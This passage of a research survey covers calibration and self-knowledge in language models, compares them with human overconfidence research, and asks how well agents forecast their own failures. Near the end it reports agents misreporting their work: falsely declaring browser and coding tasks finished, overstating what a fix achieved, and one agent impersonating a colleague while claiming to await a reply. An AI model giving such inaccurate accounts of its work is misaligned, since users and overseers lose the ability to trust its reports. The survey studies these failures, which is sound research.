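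The 148 questions also make both signals look better than they are, because van Buuren included only questions on which the answers varied without the passage. On another 41 of the 400 questions, the model answered correctly with the passage but gave the same wrong answer nearly every time without it. Asked what AFC stands for, the model answered "American Football Conference" with a passage about the Super Bowl and "Asian Football Confederation" without one. Here the top share is at its maximum and entropy is near zero, so neither signal indicates that the answer is wrong.

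### Consistency is not truth

Because of errors like this, *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that most current methods for estimating uncertainty measure consistency rather than correctness, and so give users a false sense of safety.

The objection is right about individual answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a math question on which a very small Qwen2.5 model's samples agreed on a wrong answer. The model's activations were still close to a direction associated with uncertainty, so a method that reads activations might have caught the error, though this is only one example.

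Whether stable errors ruin calibration depends on how common they are. On the science questions, they were evidently rare enough not to. They were not rare in van Buuren's experiment. Of the questions that GPT-4o mini always got right with the passage, 95 had a practically unanimous answer without it. Only 54 of those answers were right:

$$\frac{54}{54+41} \approx 57\%$$

Agreement was near 100%, but accuracy was only 57%. The same signal can be well calibrated on complete questions and far too high on incomplete ones.

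A false belief can raise token probabilities and stated confidence as well as agreement, because all three come from the same model and the same training, so switching from agreement to either of the others doesn't provide an outside check.

### Which signal degrades least?

The comparison is most complete for pressure from a user. In the experiment with persuasive messages on TriviaQA, ECE rose across three small models by an average of 0.06 for P(True), 0.08 for agreement, 0.11 for answer probability and 0.13 for stated confidence. Answer probability still had the lowest ECE after the message, at 0.25, because it had started lowest. P(True) also held up best in Tran's test of objections to Qwen2.5 7B, but it failed on the science questions, so its advantage doesn't extend to every condition or every model.

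For ambiguous questions, Goloburda and colleagues' results compare rankings only, and the signal that held up best depended on the kind of ambiguity.

| Load | Signals compared | Degraded least |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions with long reasoning | Stated, P(True), token product, agreement | Agreement |
| Long answers | Stated, P(True), several token scores | Token scores did best overall, but no comparison by position |
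| Pressure from a user | Stated, P(True), answer probability, agreement | P(True) |
| Several right answers | Stated, answer probability, entropy of samples | Answer probability and entropy (ranking only) |
| Unclear questions | Stated, answer probability, entropy of samples | Stated confidence (ranking only) |
| Missing context | Top share and entropy of samples | Entropy, with no test of stated or token-level confidence |
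| Distracting passages | No direct comparison | Unknown |
| Long inputs | No direct comparison | Unknown |

The last two gaps would be fairly easy to fill. The NOVA experiment used open-weight models, so researchers could rerun its prompts with irrelevant and false passages, record the token probabilities and draw ten answers to each question. Repeating this with neutral text of increasing length would cover long inputs.

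## How far does the comparison with human overconfidence hold?

People and language models both tend to be overconfident on hard questions, and graphs of their confidence can look alike. But different mechanisms can produce the same graph. When people and models answered the same questions, they erred in different ways.

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the early research on human calibration and found overconfidence in most tasks. When people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity, the true value fell outside it 20% to 50% of the time.

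### The hard-easy effect

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the hard-easy effect in 1977, using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets.

Models show the same pattern, but their confidence seems to respond even less to difficulty. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on high-school, college and expert questions in three sciences. With an ordinary prompt for an answer and a confidence score, accuracy fell by 58 to 60 percentage points from high-school biology to expert chemistry. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level on the expert questions, their accuracy and ECE imply that mean confidence fell by only 3 to 14 points.

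Xu and colleagues conclude that models are less sensitive to difficulty than people, but the comparison is rough because their human data came from an earlier experiment with different questions.

The human effect is also partly an artifact of how it is measured. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned about deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. A test with many of these makes almost anyone look overconfident. The hard-easy effect nearly disappeared when later critics corrected for the limits of the confidence scale and for the use of accuracy to calculate both difficulty and overconfidence.

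### How noise produces the same curve

A judge with no bias at all can show a hard-easy effect. Suppose the judge's accuracy averages $m$ over many sets of questions and is $a$ on one particular set. The judge can't observe $a$ directly and has only a noisy impression of it, $s = a + e$, where the error $e$ averages zero. The best estimate moves the impression toward the average:

$$\text{confidence} = m + k(s - m), \qquad k = \frac{\text{Var}(a)}{\text{Var}(a)+\text{Var}(e)}$$

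The noisier the impression, the smaller $k$ is. If the variance of the noise is 1.5 times the variance of the true accuracy, $k$ is 0.4. The errors cancel out over many questions, so with an average accuracy of 80%, mean confidence on a set with accuracy $a$ is

$$\text{confidence} = 0.80 + 0.4\,(a - 0.80)$$

Confidence is 86% on an easy set with 95% accuracy, or 9 points too low, and 68% on a hard set with 50% accuracy, or 18 points too high. This derivation doesn't involve a motive or a self-image.

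The same judge is perfectly calibrated if a researcher groups the results by confidence. When the impressions and errors follow normal distributions, the sets on which the judge is 68% confident have an average accuracy of 68%. The error appears only when the researcher groups them by true accuracy, which the judge didn't know.

A second mechanism gives the same line. Suppose a model has an accurate estimate of its chance of being right, but the confidence it writes is a weighted average of that estimate (weight 40%) and a habitual answer of 80% (weight 60%). Its stated confidence is then $0.48 + 0.4a$, the equation above in another form. Unlike the noisy judge, this model has the information it needs but doesn't fully use it.

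LifeEval helps separate the two explanations because its prompts state how close a guess has to be. Noisy estimates of difficulty can't easily explain why the chat models' confidence fell so little there, so for those models a habitual level of confidence is more likely. On ordinary exam questions, either explanation could apply.

### People and models on the same questions

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people more directly. The researchers used a program to generate yes-or-no reasoning questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Five older models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, answered them, and people recruited online answered questions from a subset of 2,000.

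People got 66% right with an average confidence of 70%, so they were overconfident by only 4 points. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as the people, and o1 was slightly more accurate. But even o1, the least overconfident model, overestimated its accuracy by about 20 points.

The pattern of errors differed too. When people were completely sure, they were right 81% of the time, which is close to the figures for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The differences appear at lower levels of confidence:

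| | Fall in accuracy when confidence is 10 points lower |
|---|---|
| People | About 5 points |
| Llama 3.1 | About 15 points |
| GPT-4o and o1 | About 25 points |

For a calibrated forecaster, the fall would be 10 points. People's confidence varied more than their accuracy, and at 50% confidence they were slightly underconfident, with 54% of their answers right. Lichtenstein and colleagues had noticed the same tendency in earlier research, where people acted as if they could distinguish degrees of uncertainty much more finely than they could.

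The models' confidence varied too little. Suppose a model is right 81% of the time when it gives 100% confidence, and its accuracy falls by 25 points for each 10-point drop in confidence. It is then right only 56% of the time when it gives 90%. A user who treats 90% as nearly certain will be wrong far more often with this model than with a person.

People and models were also unsure about different questions. Their average confidences on the same questions had a correlation of only 0.08. Noise in the averages would lower this correlation, but the result doesn't support the idea that models have inherited people's sense of what is difficult.

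The role a prompt assigns can also affect a model's stated confidence. Xu and colleagues told their three models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models gave higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laymen, although their accuracy was similar. Their stated confidence therefore partly reflected a stereotype of the role rather than the chance that the answer was right.

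### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning argued that doing a task well and judging how well one has done it often require the same skills. In four studies, students at Cornell University took tests of humor, logic or grammar, then estimated how they ranked among other students there. The lowest-scoring quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd.

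Popular accounts often exaggerate this result. The weakest students still rated their own performance lower than the strongest rated theirs. On the grammar test, the lowest quarter put their scores at the 61st percentile and the highest quarter put theirs at the 70th.

Critics argue that much of the pattern is regression to the mean. Self-estimates correlate only weakly with scores, so people with extreme scores usually give less extreme estimates. Someone at the 10th percentile also has much more room to guess too high than too low.

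Kruger and Dunning anticipated this objection. They replied that regression alone would make errors at the top as large as errors at the bottom, while the lowest quarter's errors were nearly four times as large. But this reply doesn't work if people also tend to rate themselves above average. The results of the grammar test show why:

| Students | Actual percentile | Estimated percentile | Error |
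|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10 | 61 | +51 |
| Highest quarter | 89 | 70 | −19 |

Both errors can be reproduced exactly by moving each group's estimates 35 points toward the middle and then raising all estimates by 16 points: $35 + 16 = 51$ and $-35 + 16 = -19$. The students' average estimate was the 68th percentile and the true average is the 50th, so they overrated themselves by 18 points overall, which is close to 16. These two shifts can therefore explain the results without assuming that the weakest students are especially poor judges of themselves.

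Kruger and Dunning have better evidence from two other experiments. In the first, students who had scored in the lowest and highest quarters of the grammar study each graded five other students' tests. The correlation between their grades and the true scores was 0.37 for the lowest quarter and 0.66 for the highest. Regression to the mean in students' estimates of their own scores can't explain this difference, because they were grading other people's work.

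In the other experiment, 140 students attempted ten logic problems, and half then received a short lesson on how to solve such problems. The lowest quarter had solved 0.3 problems on average. Students in that quarter who got the lesson lowered their estimates of how many they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who didn't raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. The scores were already fixed, so regression to the mean doesn't predict this difference.

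The lesson gave students a method for checking their old answers, which supports the claim that recognizing an error takes knowledge. It doesn't show how much of the original overestimate came from lacking that knowledge. Some later research found that low scorers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but perhaps not by enough to explain all of the overestimate.

Expertise doesn't guarantee good self-monitoring either. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* compares the two groups in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident than nonexperts but similarly poor at separating their more accurate answers from their less accurate ones.

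### Weak models or hard questions?

Kruger and Dunning compared people who took the same test, while the hard-easy effect concerns a single person or model answering questions of different difficulty. Researchers studying models have used the name "Dunning-Kruger" for both, which makes their results hard to compare.

Sun and colleagues use the name for a pattern within a single model, which is more overconfident on the questions it is less sure about. By this measure, the effect was stronger in GPT-4o and o1 than in less accurate models.

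*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) makes the opposite claim about skill. It tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. It reports that weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 were the most overconfident, and that models were more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than about Python.

The paper's statistics don't support this conclusion. The reported correlation between accuracy and overestimation is +0.775, which would mean that overestimation was higher where models did better. The figures for models are also identical to those for languages, including a p-value of about 0.00000002. With only six models, even a perfect match between two rankings has a p-value of about 0.003, so the figures for models must be wrong. The comparison between models therefore rests on a graph with six points.

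Even a correct graph of this kind would be weak evidence of a Dunning-Kruger effect. Sun and colleagues found that their five models had very similar average confidence but widely different accuracy. When two models are equally confident, the less accurate one is automatically more overconfident, even though neither has adjusted its confidence to its ability.

A better test is whether weaker models are worse at separating what they know from what they don't. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer to each one. They measured discrimination as

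$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{hit rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is how often a model answered "yes" for questions it got right, and the false alarm rate is how often it did so for questions it got wrong. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 is chance, and about 1 is moderate. Park and colleagues' published figures imply these rates:

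| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 48% | 24% | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 58% | 50% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B after training | 42% | 58% | 23% | 0.93 |

The smallest Qwen model was inaccurate and could barely distinguish the questions it could answer correctly from those it could not, as Kruger and Dunning's argument would suggest. But accuracy and this ability are only loosely related, since Gemini 3 Flash was far more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B and had almost the same $d'$.

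The last row differs most clearly from the human account. Park and colleagues trained the models by making many slightly altered copies, scoring each copy's answers and self-reports, and shifting the model toward the changes that scored best. The 1.5B model became about as good as GPT-5.2 at reporting which questions it could answer, while its trivia accuracy fell by a point. Its self-assessment improved without any gain in skill, whereas the students in Kruger and Dunning's experiment judged themselves more accurately because they had learned to solve the problems.

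### Does a model know its own limits?

A model could get a good $d'$ by recognizing which questions are hard for language models in general, without any information specific to its own abilities. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate this general skill from self-knowledge. They gave 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from six benchmarks and asked for a yes or no on whether the model could answer each one.

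They then compared the models in pairs. If Claude answers "yes" to a question and Gemini answers "no", Claude should be more likely to get it right. For models $A$ and $B$ and question $i$, Moran and Whiting measured the rank correlation between

$$c_{A,i} - c_{B,i} \quad\text{and}\quad y_{A,i} - y_{B,i}$$

where $c$ is 1 for "yes" and $y$ is 1 for a right answer. Subtracting removes any sense of difficulty that both models share. The correlation would be 1 if differences in confidence matched differences in success perfectly, and 0 if they were unrelated.

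The correlation averaged 0.037 on general-knowledge questions from SQuAD and 0.025 on olympiad math. Differences in overall ability explained even these small values, since a stronger model that answers "yes" more often will tend to be both more confident and more accurate than a weaker one, whatever the question. Among models with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark but one. A model's estimate of difficulty therefore predicted another model's success about as well as its own.

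The exception was MATH, a set of competition problems, where the correlation averaged 0.072. This correlation came almost entirely from pairs with one reasoning model and one ordinary model, because the reasoning models often solved the problem before answering whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge. Such a reply may still be useful to a user, but producing it takes nearly as much computation as solving the problem.

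The models' shared sense of difficulty wasn't very accurate either. On SQuAD, its correlation with how hard the questions were for models was 0.59, but only 0.23 on the questions where models disagreed. Most of the correlation came from questions that nearly every model got right or nearly every model got wrong.

Moran and Whiting also asked a few models the same yes-or-no question 20 times. In six of seven comparisons, the average reply of all the models predicted a model's success better than that model's own 20 replies did. On SQuAD, for example, AUROC was 0.75 for the group average and 0.62 for Claude 3 Haiku's own replies. Averaging over many different judges removes noise, so this result is weaker evidence than the pairwise test.

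The models may have useful information that their replies don't reflect. Moran and Whiting built a simple predictor from features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as the number of hedging words. It beat the model's own judgment on three of the six benchmarks. For GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, the predictor's AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.63 for the model's replies.

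Some evidence suggests that models do have self-knowledge, though it comes mostly from models with special training. Binder and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than outside observers. Park and colleagues taught a model invented facts, then trained it to assess its knowledge of ordinary trivia. The model also got better at assessing its knowledge of the invented facts, although it had not been trained to do so. The general difficulty of a question is a poor guide to whether a model knows facts that appear only in its own training, so this improvement is harder to explain without self-knowledge.

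These results are compatible. Moran and Whiting tested models as their developers released them, and asked for a yes or no before the models answered. The other experiments show that training can improve a model's access to its own knowledge, but none shows that the improvement persists with distractors or long inputs.

### More information, more confidence

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave clinical psychologists, graduate students and undergraduates a four-part case study of a young man. After each part, they answered the same five-option questions about him and stated their confidence. Average confidence rose from 33% after the first part to 53% after the last. Accuracy rose from 26% to 28%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

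Models can also become more confident as they are given more text. In the NOVA experiment, irrelevant passages raised their stated confidence. Oskamp's judges, however, were reading about the right person and had reason to expect that the details would help. The guessing games with hints are closer in form to Oskamp's study, but accuracy generally rose in those games too, so some increase in confidence was justified.

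A direct test would give a model a case study in stages, as Oskamp did, and ask the same questions after each stage. It would also need a version with neutral text of the same length. If confidence rose equally in both versions, the cause would be length rather than a false sense of knowing the person.

Seeing a model's answer can also make people more overconfident. In a second experiment by Sun and colleagues, people answered a question, saw the answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and could then revise their own. Unlike Oskamp's judges, they became more accurate with the extra information, by about 6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose by more. Overconfidence increased by 4.2 points when people saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence.

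When the model's confidence was lower, at 80% to 90%, its answer didn't improve people's accuracy, but their overconfidence rose. Showing a human reviewer a badly calibrated confidence score can therefore weaken the review.

### Working memory and attention

People can hold only a few things in mind, so a second task might leave them less capacity for judging their own performance. Experiments have given conflicting results. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau reported in 2015 that when people had to rearrange items in memory, they became worse at telling their right visual judgments from their wrong ones, although the judgments didn't get worse. Konishi and colleagues found in 2020 that this ability didn't decline when people did two tasks at once. The two studies used different second tasks, which may explain the conflict. Both concern discrimination between right and wrong judgments, so they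 don't show whether having more to hold in memory makes people more overconfident.

In the most similar experiment on a model, Qwen3-32B rated the same partial solutions with and without 16,000 tokens of filler, and its ratings were higher with the filler. As in Maniscalco and Lau's result, self-assessment shifted while the work itself stayed the same. But they measured how well people separated right answers from wrong ones, while the Qwen experiment measured only how high the ratings were.

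People and language models also have different limits. A person can't recall a number they have forgotten. A language model can draw on every token in its input, but the tokens compete for a fixed total of attention. In Liu's retrieval tests on a small Qwen model, 32,000 tokens of neutral filler did little harm, while a few statements in the same form as the evidence did a great deal. Similar items interfere with each other in human memory too, but the comparison doesn't extend to quantity, because no person could keep that much filler in mind.

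A closer test would add a second task to the prompt, such as keeping a list and reordering it, and vary how closely that task resembles the main question. Measuring accuracy, mean confidence and AUROC together would show whether the second task worsens self-assessment more than it worsens the answers. Researchers can borrow experiments and controls from studies of people, but they can't carry the results over to models, because even the human effect is in doubt.

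Lichtenstein and colleagues found that weather forecasters, who typically had several years of experience in giving probabilities, were quite well calibrated. They thought this practice might explain the result, but for some kinds of forecast they couldn't rule out other causes, such as special instructions or quantities that were easier to predict.

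## Do agents know when they are going to fail?

Current agents predict their own failures poorly. Coding agents greatly overestimate their success rates. On long web searches, an agent's confidence barely predicts the outcome until the search is almost over.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search or a shell command, reads the result and chooses the next action, until it stops or runs out of time. Its trajectory is the record of all its steps on one task.

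### Why agents face every load at once

Researchers usually test distractors, length and ambiguity separately, but agents encounter all three together. Every result goes into the prompt for the next step, so the input keeps growing. Search results and error logs contain a lot of irrelevant text and some false text. Users also leave details out of their instructions. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent could complete a desktop task once and fail when it tried again, and that its reliability depended partly on how the task was specified.

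An agent's mistakes also become part of the text it reads at the next step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

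They also had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In the median run, the first fault came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

### How errors compound

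Suppose a task takes $N$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, errors are independent and any error is fatal. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^N$$

If an agent estimates a 98% chance of success on each of 20 steps, its implied chance of completing the task is 67%. If the true rate is 95% per step, the chance is 36%. An agent overconfident by 3 points on each step would therefore be overconfident by 31 points on the whole task.

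These assumptions fail in several ways on real tasks. For example, agents can repair some of their errors. If an agent with a 95% success rate per step fixes half of its mistakes, 2.5% of its steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and its chance of finishing rises from 36% to 60%.

Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and succeeds on 90% of steps in the other half. Its average is still 95% per step, but it completes

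$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.90^{20} \approx 56\%$$

of its 20-step tasks, because the errors fall on the same tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports a similar split in practice, with runs that either go well or derail badly. It treats independent errors as a useful baseline and not as an established law.

An error can also cause further errors, which makes it more harmful even when it doesn't make the task fail by itself. A manual count in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found this pattern in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a household game). The count is subjective because it isn't always clear whether a single step was correct.

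*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on 19 models that had to complete business tasks by calling web services. The models passed 93% of single subtasks and 61% of chains of 20 subtasks, or 74% of those chains after excluding the ones that no model ever passed. Success on these long chains was 33 points higher than the product of the subtask success rates.

Some of that gap probably comes from the test. The grader checks an earlier subtask only if a later one depends on it, so an agent can skip some of the work. The failures also weren't spread evenly over the steps. Excluding chains that were never passed, 77% of failing runs had made all the required changes and failed only when delivering the final answer. Multiplying step confidences would therefore give a poor forecast even if each one were calibrated.

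### Confidence during a long search

*Last Step Matters* tracks the confidence, from 0 to 100, that agents report at every step of a task. It tests five open-weight models: Qwen3.5 27B and 122B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. The tasks were 200 questions from BrowseComp, which require persistent web searching, 289 from its Chinese counterpart and 157 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Agents could search Google and read pages, with at most 80 tool calls, and each model attempted every question eight times.

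| Point in the trajectory | Mean confidence | Success rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 77.05% | 30.77% | 0.4629 | 0.60 |
| End | 64.99% | 30.77% | 0.3422 | 0.85 |

At both points, the ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and success rate. This means the agents were overconfident, or at best calibrated, at every level of confidence.

The AUROCs cover trajectories of at least 11 steps. Even 90% of the way through, no signal reached 0.70. Stated confidence was the best signal throughout, ahead of four measures based on token probabilities, and classifiers that combined all five did no better. At the end, agreement between eight complete attempts was almost as good a signal as stated confidence, and on Humanity's Last Exam it was slightly better for both models tested. But measuring agreement requires finishing the task eight times, so it can't give an early warning.

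The halfway calibration figures need careful interpretation because the main prompt asked how likely the next step was to bring useful information. A search can have a 77% chance of turning up something useful when the whole task has a 31% chance of success. The researchers also tested two prompts that asked Qwen3.5 122B for the probability that its current path would lead to the right final answer, one within the agent's message and the other in a separate call after each step. With both, AUROC was again weak early and much higher at the end, so the choice of question doesn't explain the poor early discrimination.

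The researchers attribute this to agents repeatedly changing direction. They searched the trajectories for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence in a search that the agent later abandons has little to do with the final answer. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, AUROC was 0.49 to 0.57 just before the last switch, depending on question difficulty, and 0.74 to 0.82 five steps after it. Those later steps are also closer to the answer, so some of the improvement may come from having more evidence.

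Results on coding tasks partly support the explanation. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, agents switched direction in only 50% of runs, perhaps because their actions change files and are harder to abandon. Halfway through the runs, AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested, clearly higher than on web research.

### Turning many confidences into one

A trajectory with a confidence at every step needs a rule for combining them. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define three:

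$$C_{\text{last}} = \hat{p}_T, \qquad C_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{p}_t, \qquad C_{\text{min}} = \min_t \hat{p}_t$$

Using the last value assumes that the final judgment is decisive. The mean describes the run as a whole, and using the minimum assumes that a run is only as reliable as its weakest step.

Different ways of combining an agent's confidence across steps can give very different estimates. In one BrowseComp run from *Last Step Matters*, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence over seven steps was 70%, 65%, 60%, 55%, 85%, 90% and 95%, and it found the right man. The last value is 95%, the mean is 74% and the minimum is 55%. Multiplying all seven, as in the compounding formula, gives 11%, which is far too low here because the first four searches didn't all have to succeed.

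The next table compares the rules. The web research column averages the 15 combinations of model and question set in *Last Step Matters*, and the other columns come from Zhang and colleagues' tests of an ordinary agent, without the methods they propose:

| Rule | AUROC, web research | AUROC, ALFWorld | AUROC, WebShop | ECE, ALFWorld | ECE, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
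| Mean | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Minimum | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The last confidence separates successes from failures much better than the other two measures. The minimum has the lowest ECE, but this is weak evidence in its favor. The minimum can never be higher than the other two, and lowering an overconfident agent's scores tends to reduce its ECE whether or not the new scores identify the failures.

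### Forecasts on coding tasks

Coding tasks suit direct forecasts of success because a solution either passes the tests or fails them. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires substantial changes to real software. One instance of a model attempted each task. A separate instance of the same model estimated the chance of success from the task description and the existing code, from part of the trajectory, or from the finished patch. The second instance could read files but not run the tests.

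| When the model made the forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex: forecast | AUROC | Gemini 3 Pro: forecast | AUROC | Claude Opus 4.5: forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 0.62 | 99% | 0.53 | 64% | 0.64 |
| 25% of the way | 67% | 0.53 | 87% | 0.49 | 58% | 0.62 |
| 50% of the way | 63% | 0.51 | 80% | 0.64 | 37% | 0.52 |
| 75% of the way | 47% | 0.53 | 67% | 0.64 | 17% | 0.52 |
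| After the attempt | 73% | 0.58 | 77% | 0.51 | 61% | 0.55 |
| After, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 62% | 0.57 | 47% | 0.64 |
| Actual success | 35% | | 22% | | 27% | |

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the attempt than after seeing the finished patch, although with 100 tasks the differences are within chance. A plausible but wrong patch may reassure the reviewer. In one case, the model forecast a 45% chance of success before the attempt and identified the main risk, finding the exact name of a browser setting. After reading the patch, it raised its forecast to 82%, but the patch failed.

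Forecasts fell during the attempt, but by about the same amount on successes as on failures. Claude's lowest ECE, 0.19, came at the halfway point, where its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. A forecast that drops from 58% to 17% has to pass the true success rate of 27%, so a low ECE at that point doesn't mean the forecasts separated failures from successes. Asking the models to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts almost equally on successes and failures. It lowered the other two models' forecasts more on failures, though again chance could explain the difference.

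Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend. They asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to forecast their chance of success after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so AUROC improved at first and then fell below its starting value. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident.

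The two studies used different models and tasks, but the source of the forecast may also matter. Barkan and colleagues had agents judge their own work in progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had a second instance judge it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models give higher confidence to answers presented as their own, which is consistent with this tendency. Giving the same partial trajectories to the agent and to a second instance would test whether the source of the forecast matters.

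Agents also act on these forecasts. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding jobs in a row, to accept or decline. A model gained a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure, and half of the jobs were within its ability. Even after seeing its earlier failures, every model forecast a success rate above 50% on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, so their losses came mainly from overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the few models that improved substantially, learned to accept about half the jobs but hardly got better at picking the ones it could do.

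### What a forecast is based on

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three open-weight models to forecast their success before attempting command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points and two 9-billion-parameter models by 22 and 38. On the harder one, success rates were 10 to 24 points lower, but overconfidence was only 2 or 3 points higher. The models' forecasts were therefore lower by most of the gap in success, which is better than most models did on the exam questions in Michael and colleagues' study.

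The models were worse at accounting for their own ability. On one task involving secure connections to a server, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5 9B in none, though each had forecast an 88% chance of success. This is a single example, but it fits Moran and Whiting's finding that a model's sense of difficulty is mostly not specific to that model.

Research mathematics is a much harder case. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, then worked on them with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved nine of the 87, or 10.3%. Its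 Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

The model solved nine of 87 open conjectures, which is a considerable achievement, and its forecasts helped to rank the problems (AUROC 0.71). But it was overconfident, solving only 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, along with 5 of the other 70. The model chose the problems with its highest estimates, which inflates its overconfidence because these include problems it overestimated by chance. The selection is still realistic, since an agent that chooses its own work will make the same mistake.

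Agents' confidence often ranks successes above failures less reliably on software tasks. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.57 for a coding agent's stated confidence, against 0.77 for a score computed with a small model trained to imitate the agent. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), agents trained on the outcomes of their own tasks learned to recognize earlier which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts would fail.

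### Declaring a task finished

Most agents report that a task is done without giving a probability, and users will tend to read that report as high confidence. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) measures how often the report is wrong when researchers make web tasks harder. Four of six agents that read pages as text declared at least 99% of these runs complete, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared only about 65% of runs complete, but 55% and 58% of those had failed, so declaring completion less often didn't make their reports much more reliable.

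In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status, which would have shown that the return had failed. Forgeries are rare in ordinary use, so a calibrated agent could reasonably trust such a message there, and these failure rates overstate the problem for normal browsing.

Coding agents make similar claims without any forged evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 false claims, 69.3% of those it found, as overstatements of what the work achieved. One agent raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results at a time, so the higher limit had no effect. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026),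 Anthropic now measures false completion claims before release, and OpenAI lists overclaiming among the misaligned behaviors of GPT-5.6 in coding.

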